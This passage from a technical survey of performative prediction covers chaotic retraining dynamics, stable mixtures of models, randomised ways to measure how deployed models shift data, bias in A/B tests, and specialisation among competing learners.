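| Total influence L | Learning rate η | u | Slope at 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.94 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.50 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 15 | −2.15 | Chaos |

The slope is the factor by which one round multiplies a small error. If p is v + δ, its log-odds are too high by about δ/(v(1 − v)), and the update takes off uδ. Converting back to a weight leaves an error of

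δ × (1 − u·v(1 − v))

The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so stability fails when u·v(1 − v) exceeds 2. In the simulated example, the factor is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), which falls below −1 when L exceeds about 8.5 if η is 0.05. Taking small steps makes the system much more stable. If the funds refitted in full, it would already fail at L = 1, where the spectral radius passes 1.

Just above L = 8.5, the system falls into a cycle of two models. At L = 10, for example, the weight alternates between about 0.90 and 0.50. Near L = 12, the cycle of two becomes a cycle of four. At L = 14, the weights run 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, and no pattern repeats. A second run that starts at 0.201 instead of 0.200 stays close at first, but after 15 rounds the two weights are 0.46 and 0.37. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues,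 2019) reports the same progression from cycles of two to cycles of four to chaos. The paper uses the same equation to describe drivers who shift between two routes according to the latest travel times.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, with two features and any fixed learning rate, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic once L is large enough. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two come arbitrarily close infinitely often, but also move more than some fixed distance apart infinitely often. They prove this by finding a path that rises at first but has fallen below its starting point by the third round. Tien-Yien Li, James Yorke and others showed that such a path implies chaos and cycles of every length.

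A system can meet the definition of Li–Yorke chaos and still settle into a regular cycle from almost every starting point, so the simulations matter as much as the theorem. The theorem's statement also leaves out an exception. Chotibut and colleagues show that when v is exactly one half, the equation never gets beyond a cycle of two, however large the influence.

### Why added learners can end in chaos

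Each fund chooses its step to reduce its own error on the present data. But the other funds take the same step, and the price then moves against all of them. The combined response grows with L while η stays the same, so the slope falls as funds join. Suppose each fund has an influence of 0.1 and η is 0.05. The system settles with 85 funds but starts to cycle with 86. With η = 0.001, cycling starts at around 4,750 funds. A lower learning rate allows more funds to join before cycling starts, but no fixed rate is low enough for every number of funds. A rate that falls over time does not help either if the total influence grows as fast.

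All this assumes that each newcomer adds influence. The λᵢ represent capital, so if new funds only take capital from the old ones, L stays the same and the number of funds makes no difference. Influence can also grow without newcomers. Piliouras and Yu give the example of more drivers following a navigation app's recommendations.

The proof assumes that all the funds start with the same model, but this is not a severe restriction in the simulated example. Funds with different models still face the same price, which shifts all their log-odds by the same amount. The rest of the update brings their models closer together, so they end up acting like one large fund. A single fund with an influence of 14 would be just as chaotic, so the chaos does not depend on competition between funds.

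### A stable mixture of unstable models

Even when the weight changes chaotically, its long-run average is exactly 0.7. Over T rounds, the log-odds change by −u times the sum of the differences pₜ − v. Because the log-odds stay within a fixed range, the average difference must shrink to zero as T grows.

The swings still increase the funds' errors. In the cycle at L = 10, each fund has an average squared error of 303.8. A fund that had used 0.7 in every round, on the same data, would have averaged 295.4. The difference of 8.4 per round is the fund's average regret, which is its average loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If all the funds had used 0.7, the data would have been different too, and each would have averaged 255.1. Chotibut and colleagues found that regret and travel times both rise above their equilibrium values as soon as the first cycle appears. With two identical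 routes and very heavy traffic, nearly all drivers end up on the same route and switch together every round, and the average travel time approaches twice the minimum.

A no-regret method's average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever data arrive. Exponentiated gradient has this property only if its learning rate is small enough for the size of the losses and the number of rounds. It lacks the property when it cycles or behaves chaotically at a fixed learning rate.

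For learners that do have no regret, Farina and Perdomo prove a form of stability that requires nothing of the distribution map. The response may be as strong as one likes, and it may jump. What becomes stable is a mixture, meaning a random choice among models. To define this, draw a model θ from the mixture, then draw a data point z from D(θ), the data which that model produces. The mixture is ε-stable if

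average of ℓ(z; θ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ′) + ε for every single model θ′

Both averages are over the same draws, so θ′ is evaluated on the data that the mixture produced. A mixture that always picks the same model is ε-stable if that model is within ε of the best fit to the data it produces, so the definition extends the older one. The theorem is that if a learner has deployed θ₁, …, θ_T, the mixture that picks each of them with equal probability is ε-stable, on average over the samples, where ε is the average regret.

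The proof bounds how much better any rival model θ′ would have done, on average, on the distributions D(θ₁), …, D(θ_T). On the data points the learner collected, this advantage is at most the average regret, by the definition of regret. Each point is a fresh draw from the distribution of the model then in use, so the collected points differ from the full distributions only by chance, and these differences average out to zero. The argument works however the population responds, because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model is a mild case of such an opponent.

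Several common methods qualify. For convex losses, gradient descent with steps that shrink like 1/√t has average regret of order 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all past data lowers this to about (log T)/T. Refitting to the latest data alone does not qualify.

In the alternating forecast example, the forecaster that used only the latest outcome had a loss of 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of one half would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. Its regret is therefore 0.75 a round and never falls, so an equal mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 isn't stable. A forecaster that fits all past outcomes instead publishes their mean. Starting from 0, it publishes 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching one half even though the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. Its loss averages about 0.275 over the first hundred rounds and approaches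 0.25, the lowest possible in this example.

The theorem also holds for several learners, with almost the same proof. If every learner has no regret on its own data, then the record of their joint deployments is a stable mixture, with ε equal to the largest average regret among them. Unlike Narang and colleagues, Farina and Perdomo need no limit on the learners' combined influence. But because the mixture is over rounds, reproducing it would require drawing a past round at random and having all the learners redeploy their models from that round. If each learner drew its own round independently, they could deploy combinations of models that never occurred, which the guarantee would not cover. Competing companies are unlikely to coordinate like this, so for them the theorem mainly describes deployments they have already made.

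A mixture also avoids the PPAD-hardness of finding a single stable model, but it can take many deployments. Reaching an ε of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments for a general convex loss, and a large platform may deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. Its algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range of models, then calculates the weights of the mixture without further deployments. For a model with 20 parameters and the same ε, it needs about a hundred deployments, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It would need more deployments than the older method for a model with a million parameters, and the result so far covers only one learner.

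Farina and Perdomo show that when the data respond weakly enough for the single-learner ratio εβ/γ to be at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture their algorithm finds is a stable model to the same accuracy. This single model can replace the mixture, so the random choice is only needed when the data respond more strongly.

### What a stable mixture leaves open

The guarantee applies to an average over many rounds, but people are affected by whichever model is running today, and that model may fit its own data badly. If an organisation deploys the mixture itself, two applicants with identical finances may get different answers because they were randomly assigned different models.

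A stable mixture, like a single stable model, can have a high loss. In an example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast matches the probability it produces. An equal mixture of 50% and slightly over 50% does match on average, and it is very nearly stable. Its average squared error is about 0.25, which is close to the worst possible, while always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would give an error of only 0.01.

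The learner's loss may also have little to do with users' interests. If a lender's high interest rates push borrowers into default, its model can still have a low loss, as long as it predicts the defaults.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as a listener's habits do. The sequence of models then does nearly as well as any single model would have done on the data from that history. But a different model would have led to a different history, and drawing old models at random would not recreate the original history.

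The theorem also needs a method with no regret, which in practice means a convex loss. Without convexity, there may be no mixture that is even roughly stable. Suppose models and data are numbers between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², and the data always equal the deployed model. The loss is highest when the model matches the data, so every deployed model has a loss of 1. For any mixture, either 0 or 1 would have a loss at least 0.25 lower on the data that mixture produces. Because it needs convexity, the theorem does not directly cover neural networks, which include most large recommenders and language models.

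### What an operator would see in the log

An operator who keeps every deployed model and its data can usually tell these regimes apart.

| Regime | Change from one model to the next | Running average of the models | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady approach | Same direction each time, and shrinking | Approaches the final model | Falls to zero |
| Approach with overshoot | Reverses each time, but shrinks | Approaches the final model | Falls to zero |
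| Cycle | Stays large, and the same models come back every two, four or more rounds | Levels off | Levels off above zero |
| Chaos | Stays large, and near-repeats soon break up | Levels off | Stays above zero |
| Runaway | Grows | Drifts, unless the swings cancel out | Grows |

The ratio of each change to the previous one gives some early warning. Near a stable model in the hedge-fund example, this ratio is the slope. At η = 0.05, it is 0.50 when L is 1.4 and −0.89 when L is 8. The system settles in both cases, but when L is 8, each change reverses most of the previous one, and a little more influence would start a cycle.

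Sampling noise can look like chaos. A system that has settled still jitters if each model is trained on a small sample, but quadrupling the sample size halves the jitter, whereas it hardly changes chaotic swings. When Piliouras and Yu had the learner estimate its slopes from small samples, the settings that had settled before still settled, with some jitter, and the chaotic one stayed chaotic.

The log may also be too short to show a cycle. A four-round cycle takes eight rounds to repeat once, which is two years for a bank that retrains every quarter.

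Successive models can change very little even while the data keep changing. A learner that fits all its past data changes less and less because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. In the alternating example, the forecasts approach one half while the outcomes keep flipping. The operator can detect this by fitting a second model to the latest batch alone, without deploying it, and measuring how much it differs from the one in use.

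## Measuring how strongly each learner moves the data

A log of deployed models can show that a system cycles, but it rarely shows which learner's influence makes it cycle. The hard part of filling in a row of the reflexivity matrix is measuring how strongly each learner's model affects the data, because a learner's own model, its rivals' models and outside events all change its data at once. Fybish and Susnjak call the shifts that a model causes endogenous and the rest exogenous. An ageing population, for example, changes a hospital's patients whatever the hospital's model predicts.

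### Why logs rarely separate the causes

In the pricing example, firm 1's demand is 10 − 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂. If both firms start at the same price and retrain on the same schedule, their prices are equal in every round, and the log shows only that demand falls by 0.3 when both prices rise by one unit. An effect of −0.6 from the firm's own price and 0.3 from its rival's fits this log perfectly, but so do −0.3 and 0, or −1.3 and 1. If the same numbers hold for both firms, the spectral radius is 0.9 for the first pair, 0.3 for the second and 2.3 for the third.

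Real competitors' models differ, but their prices may still move closely together because the models train on overlapping data and respond to the same events. If the correlation between two firms' prices is r, the standard error of each estimated effect (the typical size of its chance error) is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the prices were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, the analyst needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision. Outside events can also bias the estimates. If both firms raise their prices because demand grows before a holiday, the analyst may wrongly conclude from the log that higher prices attract customers.

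This problem arises even with a single learner. A bank's model usually gives the same prediction to any two applicants with the same features, so the bank can't easily tell whether risky-looking applicants defaulted because of their finances or because of the interest rate it charged them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the remedy of training a second model that takes the first model's prediction as an extra input. This isolates the prediction's effect only under further assumptions, and the paper considers effects on outcomes but not on who applies.

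### Random changes to deployed models

The most reliable way to break the correlation is to change the deployed models at random. Suppose the two firms run a trial around their stable price in 400 similar towns. In each town, each firm tosses its own coin and charges either 8.2 or 7.2, and neither retrains during the trial. Demand also varies between towns for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. Firm 1's average demand might then be:

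| | Firm 2 charges 8.2 | Firm 2 charges 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 8.2 | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| Firm 1 charges 7.2 | 8.10 | 7.95 |

Firm 1's demand averages 7.40 at its own high price and 8.025 at its low one, so the estimated effect of its own price is −0.625. Its demand averages 7.85 when firm 2's price is high and 7.575 when it is low, so the estimated effect of firm 2's price is 0.275. In this example, each entry of the reflexivity matrix is the size of an effect on demand, so the estimated first row is (0.625, 0.275). The true row is (0.6, 0.3).

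The standard error of each entry is σ/(h√n), where σ is the standard deviation of demand, h is half the gap between the two prices and n is the number of towns. Here it is 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.1, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.82 for the own effect and 0.08 to 0.47 for the rival's. If firm 2 estimates its row from the same trial, the standard error of the spectral radius is also about 0.1, so the firms couldn't tell the true value of 0.9 from the threshold of 1. To halve the error, they would need 1,600 towns or twice the price gap. A wider gap needs fewer towns but costs more revenue, and if demand responds unevenly to price, the estimate is an average over a wide range instead of the effect near the current price.

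The timing of the measurement also matters. Suppose firm 1 runs the trial alone and waits until firm 2 has retrained and settled. For each unit that firm 1 adds to its price, firm 2 adds 0.19 to its own, which sends some customers back to firm 1, so firm 1 measures an own effect of −0.54. That number may be useful to firm 1, but it is the wrong entry for the matrix because it includes firm 2's response. Firm 1 also can't randomise firm 2's price, so it can't estimate the effect of that price unless firm 2 cooperates or the price happens to vary by chance.

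An entry of the matrix bounds the effect of a change in any direction, but in a model with many parameters, random perturbations mostly show the effects of typical directions and can miss the worst one. An analyst can more easily vary a few meaningful settings, such as the weight a recommender gives to watch time. Narang and colleagues also use random perturbations in their adaptive gradient method for reaching a Nash equilibrium.

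### How sampling error carries over between rounds

Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, work out how far sampling noise leaves the learners' models from the stable equilibrium. If every learner trains on N data points per round, the models in round t are approximately normally distributed around those that exact retraining would have produced. Their covariance is Σₜ/N, where

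Σₜ = Sₜ + J Σₜ₋₁ Jᵀ

Sₜ is the new sampling error. J describes how a small change in the deployed models moves the best-fitting ones, which makes it a signed, local counterpart of the reflexivity matrix.

In the pricing example, J multiplies an error shared by both firms by 0.3 and an error in the gap between their prices by 0.9. If each firm sets its price from 400 observations of demand, sampling adds an error of about 0.05 to each price in each round. After many rounds, the standard error levels off at 0.037 for the average price and 0.16 for the gap. Within two standard errors, the firms would know the equilibrium's average price to about 0.07 and the gap only to about 0.32.

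The theorem applies only when the learners' combined influence passes the test of Narang and colleagues and nothing but the models changes the data. To use the formula, an analyst also has to estimate J, which takes the kind of trial just described.

To find the Nash equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues propose deploying randomly drawn models, fitting a formula for how the data depend on the deployed models, and computing the equilibrium that the formula implies. More data reduce the sampling error but don't correct a formula of the wrong form. In the single-learner result they build on, a formula whose predicted distribution is off by up to η can add up to 4aη to the loss, where a is the largest possible size of the loss. With a = 1 and η = 0.05, that is up to 0.2.

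### Performative power

A regulator may only want to know how far one company could move people if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this:

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is a person's data under the present system, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses the people, the data, the distance and the set of actions. For a video service, the investigator could study viewers and measure the hours they spend on radical content, or study video makers and measure the length and type of their videos. Because P is a maximum over the actions, the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. Unlike sensitivity, performative power can be measured without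 access to a model's parameters.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people, so it can fit its present data instead. They also model applicants who change their features to pass a firm's threshold. In this model, when two firms offer perfect substitutes, each has zero performative power at the Nash equilibrium, because competition has already driven the thresholds to the lowest level available. Few real services are perfect substitutes, however. Performative power also doesn't measure harm, since a firm may be able to move people towards something good for them.

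A natural experiment can provide a lower bound on a firm's power without anyone's cooperation. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam studied search advertising with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. They found that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, which Hardt and colleagues note is 21% of the second slot's average click rate. This effect is a lower bound on the firm's power over everybody only if the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click.

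### The search experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power directly, without help from the search companies. They had in mind an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. A central question in the case was how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

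The researchers wrote a browser extension that altered Google and Bing pages before the user saw them. Each alteration took about 40 milliseconds. For each Google search, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered ones. Some of these swapped two of the top three ordinary results, some hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and one did both. Anyone who repeated a search got the same version. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed each person's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

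| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks the result loses |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| First result moves down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Shopping box appears* | 23% for the first result |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear* | 44% for the first result |
| First result moves down one place and shopping box appears* | 53% |
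| First result moves down one place, and advertisements and shopping box appear* | 66% |

\* Only for searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. But the Commission had found a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places, which makes the result more credible. The researchers assumed that an altered page doesn't change how a person behaves in later searches, so they kept the changes small. The Commission's investigation had included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

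Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so every order the researchers tried was close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that treat all users alike. A search engine that retrained only on raw clicks would tend to keep the order it already had. Google's order was still better than the alternatives in one respect, since its first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there. The experiment measures how a ranking changes clicks, but not how those clicks would change the next ranking model.

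### When both arms of a test train on the same data

A company normally measures the effect of a new algorithm with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new algorithm and the rest keep the old one. Often both algorithms continue to train on the pooled data from all users, so each changes the data the other learns from. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

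Suppose a new algorithm tries out more unfamiliar items, and its only effect on engagement comes from the data these trials produce, which would raise engagement by 4% if everybody used the algorithm. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an ordinary test that splits users evenly shows no difference if both algorithms benefit equally from the data. If each algorithm trains only on its own users' data, the test shows 2%, because the new algorithm gets half the data it would have after a full launch. If the company assigns each cluster of similar users to a single algorithm, and a quarter of the learning still crosses between clusters, the test shows 3%. A stricter design divides the items as well as the users, but this adds an error if one algorithm gains more than the other from a large catalogue.

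In a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, the ordinary test's estimate of how often users took up recommendations was nearly ten times too high in the worst cases. All three alternatives reduced the bias. In the main comparison, dividing both users and items worked best and clustering worked worst, but only clustering didn't introduce an error in the opposite direction.

They also found signs of the bias in a test on a recommender with millions of users. A quarter of the traffic, assigned by country, got more recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries that kept the old algorithm, and it rose more where people's tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. This correlation doesn't prove the mechanism, but it is what one would expect if data from the treated countries were changing the recommendations elsewhere.

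The bias can make the worse algorithm look better in a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average payoffs. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it uses the other's data to find the best option, and its expected total loss stays bounded. The exploring algorithm still loses payoff when it tries worse options, so the test favours the greedy one, which would do far worse after a full launch. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the test ranks the two correctly in the cases covered by the paper's proofs.

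They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users and checking whether overall performance improves. In their simulation, the warning came only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the traffic, after a company would have switched almost everybody. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports a bias in favour of the old algorithm at the games company Roblox. Most of the training data there come from the old algorithm, so a test on a few users tends to underrate the new one.

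*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes training both algorithms on the pooled data, with different weights for each. A separate model estimates q(x), the probability that a data point with features x came from the new algorithm. If the new algorithm has a share p of the users, weighting each point by q(x)/p makes the pooled data match what the new algorithm would have produced alone, and weighting by (1 − q(x))/(1 − p) does the same for the old one. For example, if each algorithm has half the users but 60% of the data on long videos come from the new one, each of those points gets a weight of 1.2 in training the new algorithm's model and 0.8 in training the old algorithm's model.

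Si compared the methods on a simulated video service with 1.28 million users per test. The table gives results for the share of short videos that people watched. The last column is from tests where both groups had the same algorithm, so about 5% of them should show a significant difference by chance.

| Training data | Average error (percentage points) | Spread between repeated tests (percentage points) | False alarms |
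|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Separate | 0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Pooled and weighted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate training removes most of the bias, but its usual error bars are badly wrong. The standard calculation treats users as independent, but a chance error in one algorithm's model affects every user who gets that algorithm. Weighting has a milder form of the same problem. A company that uses either method should therefore test identical algorithms against each other several times to measure how much the results vary. *BAFF* (2026) addresses the same interference in tests of real-time ad bidding.

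### Outside drift and the cost of influence

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside events to the single-learner theory. In round t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

where D(θ) responds to the model, Pₜ changes for unrelated reasons, and αₜ is the weight of the unrelated part. Each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. A ratio εβ/γ of 1.2 fails the usual test, but if a quarter of the data come from outside, the factor is 0.9 and retraining closes in on the stable model. The stable model itself moves as Pₜ changes, though. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from chasing it is at most proportional to the starting distance plus the total distance the stable model travels. Successful retraining is therefore poor evidence that people respond weakly to a model, since unresponsive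 data may be holding the system steady.

Their framework takes the weights αₜ as given, but a randomised trial can make estimating them unnecessary. In the 400-town trial, a national rise in demand would add the same amount to all four averages and leave the differences unchanged. The differences reflect (1 − αₜ) times the response of the part of the data that reacts, which is the quantity used in the stability test. The estimate goes out of date if the outside share changes. If a learner's data become more responsive, it could lose stability even if it retrains the same way.

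*Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann, Fischer Abaigar and colleagues (2026), studies how well findings about a sample, such as an app's current users, carry over to everyone who might use it when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves bounds on the resulting error and shows that retraining on the altered sample can improve them. It illustrates the bounds with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017, using predictions that guide which unemployed people go to which job training. It also finds that the more a model changes the data, the less it can learn from them. For someone measuring influence, this is a reason not to rely on very large perturbations, even though they give the smallest standard errors.

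### Measuring a whole market

None of these studies measured the full matrix of influences in a live market. Mahrous and Di Pietro used only simulations, and the search experiment measured one company's effect on one kind of behaviour. Since Kehrenberg and colleagues found no measured distribution map even for a single learner, a measured matrix for several competitors probably doesn't exist.

If every firm varies its price independently, the same 400 towns can serve for ten firms almost as well as for two. The bigger problem is that small errors add up across a large matrix, because its entries record only the size of each influence, not its sign. Suppose 100 learners have no influence on one another or on their own data, and an analyst estimates every entry with a standard error of 0.1. The estimates will have an average size of about 0.08, and the estimated spectral radius will be about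 8, though the true value is 0. To bring the estimate down to 0.1, the analyst would need 6,400 times as much data, or would have to know in advance which learners can't affect each other.

Access is a bigger problem, because all the learners would have to vary their models at random on a shared timetable and stop retraining during the trial. The analyst would also need each learner's loss function and data, as well as groups of users who don't influence one another. Competitors have little reason to agree to this, and coordinating their prices for a trial could break competition law. A regulator with the power to order such a trial could run one, and so could a platform that all the learners work through, such as an advertising exchange. An outsider with a browser extension can change what people see, but can't observe how the companies' next models change in response.

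## When users choose between learners

When people can switch services, they tend to choose the one that predicts them best, and each service trains on data from its own users. Suppose a social media platform recommends little that young people like. They spend less time there and contribute less of its training data, so its next model fits them worse. If this is the only platform, young people may drop out of the data altogether, but if there is a second, they can move there, and that platform's model then gets better at predicting them.

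### Why each group ends up with one learner

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models this loop by dividing the population into subpopulations. A subpopulation can be an age group, a single person or one kind of task, such as homework questions put to language models. Subpopulation i makes up a share βᵢ of the population, and its data always come from the same distribution. Only its choice of learner changes. A fraction αᵢⱼ of it uses learner j, which trains on data from whatever mixture of subpopulations it attracts. The risk Rᵢ(θⱼ) is the average loss of learner j's model on subpopulation i.

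In each round, users move first and the learners then update their models. In one version, users move according to

new αᵢⱼ ∝ αᵢⱼ × exp(−γRᵢ(θⱼ))

where γ controls how quickly they move. Suppose half of a group uses a service with a risk of 1, the other half uses one with a risk of 2, and γ is 0.5. If the models stay the same, 62% of the group uses the better service after one round and 73% after two.

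The results hold for any rule with risk-reducing updates, not just this one. An update is risk-reducing if users' moves don't raise their average loss under the current models, and learners' model changes don't raise the average loss on their current users. Full retraining and short enough gradient steps both qualify.

Total risk is the average loss over the whole population, with each person counted at the service they use:

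total risk = sum over all i and j of βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ)

Total risk falls when users move to a better service or a learner fits its current users better, so it never rises from one round to the next. The stable outcomes are its local minima, where no small change in the models or in the users' choices would lower it. Cycles like the one in the hedge-fund example cannot occur here, because each group's data stay the same and users and learners both gain from a lower loss.

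The test based on the reflexivity matrix can't detect this kind of stability. A system that passes the test has only one equilibrium, but if two learners settle on different models, swapping those models gives a second equilibrium.

Dean and colleagues also prove that, with one fragile exception, a stable outcome assigns each subpopulation to a single learner. Suppose two learners serve a group equally well and each has half of it. If a few members move to the second learner, its next model will fit the group slightly better and the first learner's will fit it slightly worse, so more members follow. The exception is a group for which both learners have the best possible model, since extra members then change nothing. The general proof uses the total risk when every learner has the best fit for its users. This risk is a concave (dome-shaped) function of the share of each group that each learner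 serves, so its minima lie at the corners, where every share is 0 or 1.

In a simulation, Dean and colleagues had three learners predict commuting times from 2018 Census data for California. The data were real, but people's choices between learners followed the model's rule. The subpopulations were six racial groups that made up between 1.2% and 61% of the total. Each group began split about equally among the learners and ended up entirely with one. Total risk fell throughout, although the risks of individual groups and learners sometimes rose.

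Real markets show similar divisions. Most people who stream music use Tencent in China, Spotify in Mexico and Anghami in the Middle East and North Africa. Dean and colleagues claim only that retraining would reinforce such divisions, not that it is their main cause.

### Two stable outcomes from the same groups

A small example shows how much can depend on the starting point. Three groups of equal size have targets of 0, 4 and 10. Two learners each predict one number, the mean target of their users, and each group uses the learner whose prediction is nearer. If both learners have users, there are three possible splits:

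| Groups at each learner | Predictions | Total squared error | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 4} and {10} | 2 and 10 | 8 | Yes |
| {0} and {4, 10} | 0 and 7 | 18 | Yes |
| {0, 10} and {4} | 5 and 4 | 50 | No, group 0 moves |

If the learners start with predictions of 1 and 8, group 4 is nearer to the first learner, and the total error ends at 8. If they start at 1 and 6, group 4 is nearer to the second learner, and the total ends at 18.

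Once the total error is 18, nobody gains by switching learners alone. A member of group 4 has an error of 9 with the present learner and would have 16 with the other. But if more than a fifth of the group switched together and both learners retrained, the rest would follow. If exactly a fifth switched, the retrained learners would predict 0.67 and 7.33, which are equally far from 4. This is an equilibrium, but a slight change in either direction would send the whole group to one learner or the other.

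The procedure is the same as the standard algorithm for k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of k cluster centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Here the points are the groups and the centres are the learners' models. The algorithm can stop at a poor clustering, and finding the best one is NP-hard even for two clusters when the points have many dimensions, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Ordinary retraining therefore can't be expected to find the lowest total risk.

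The gap between a stable outcome and the best one can also be much larger than 18 against 8. Suppose two groups with targets of 0 and 1 each make up 49.5% of the population, and a third group, with a target of 50, makes up 1%. If the small group has one learner to itself and the other two groups share another, the average squared error is about 0.25. If the small group instead shares a learner with the group at 1, the outcome is also stable, but the average squared error is about 23.5. Dean and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the ratio between the two errors has no upper limit.

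### Choosing the starting models

*Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, Curmei and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose better starting models when one provider runs all k services and has no data before launching them.

1. Pick a user at random, find out what that person wants, and build the first service around it.
2. Let everyone choose among the services that exist so far, and record each person's loss.
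3. Pick another user, with a probability proportional to that person's loss, and build the next service around what they want.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k services.

In the three-group example, starting the two models at randomly chosen groups leads to the worse outcome a third of the time, when the chosen groups are 0 and 4. This procedure lowers the chance to about 15%, because group 10 has a large loss, and so is likely to be selected, until a model is placed near it.

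Bose and colleagues prove that the expected total loss just after the procedure is at most K(2 + log k) times the lowest possible, where K depends on how much the loss functions differ among users who belong together. For ordinary k-means K is 8, so with two services the proof guarantees only that the expected loss is at most about 22 times the lowest possible. In tests on commuting times from the US Census and film ratings from MovieLens, later retraining converged faster and to a lower loss after this procedure than after the other starting methods. One of those methods, which always picked the person with the highest loss, worked well on the Census data with fewer than ten services but did worse than picking people at random when there were more.

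A variant gives members of small demographic groups a higher chance of selection, to keep the average loss of the worst-off group low. Competing companies can't coordinate their starting models this way, but a newcomer could apply the same idea if it could find out which users get poor predictions from the existing services.

### How many learners are best for users

With one learner, the three-group example has a single prediction of 4.67 and a total squared error of about 51. A second learner cuts the total to 8 or 18, but Group 4's error rises from 0.4 to 4 or 9 because the group is no longer near the middle of its learner's users.

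Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 subpopulations that began with two learners. Each time the market settled, a randomly chosen learner split into two copies, each with half its users. Total risk fell as the number of learners grew, but risk rose for some groups. They also prove that such a split lowers total risk after any small disturbance, unless the original learner already had the best possible model for every group it served.

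These results assume that each learner knows the exact distribution of its users' data. In practice, a new competitor also leaves less data for the others. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated predictors that each began with a small random sample. Users arrived one at a time, and each user's data went only to the predictor that user chose. Users were e^α times as likely to pick a given correct predictor as a given incorrect one, so a higher α meant better choices.

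The predictors specialised without being designed to. When α was high, each of four neural networks became good at recognising one or two of five hand postures and poor at the rest. In a test on income data with eight competing predictors, one specialised in men and another in women. The predictors were also less accurate on the general population than predictors given the same amount of randomly chosen data.

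Users could be worse off with either too few or too many competing predictors. On the posture data, they got the most accurate predictions when 16 nearest-neighbour predictors (which copy the answer from the most similar past case) competed. An example that Ginart and colleagues use to illustrate their theory helps explain why. In it, one predictor with all the data is right 90% of the time, two with half the data each are right 85% of the time, and a predictor with only its initial sample is right 55% of the time. If users are three times as likely to choose a correct predictor as an incorrect one, they get the right answer 90% of the time with one predictor, 91.4% with two whose errors are independent, and 78.6% with a very large number. The best number depends on how well users choose. Dividing the data has no benefit if they choose at random, but even many weak predictors can serve them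 well if they nearly always find a correct one.

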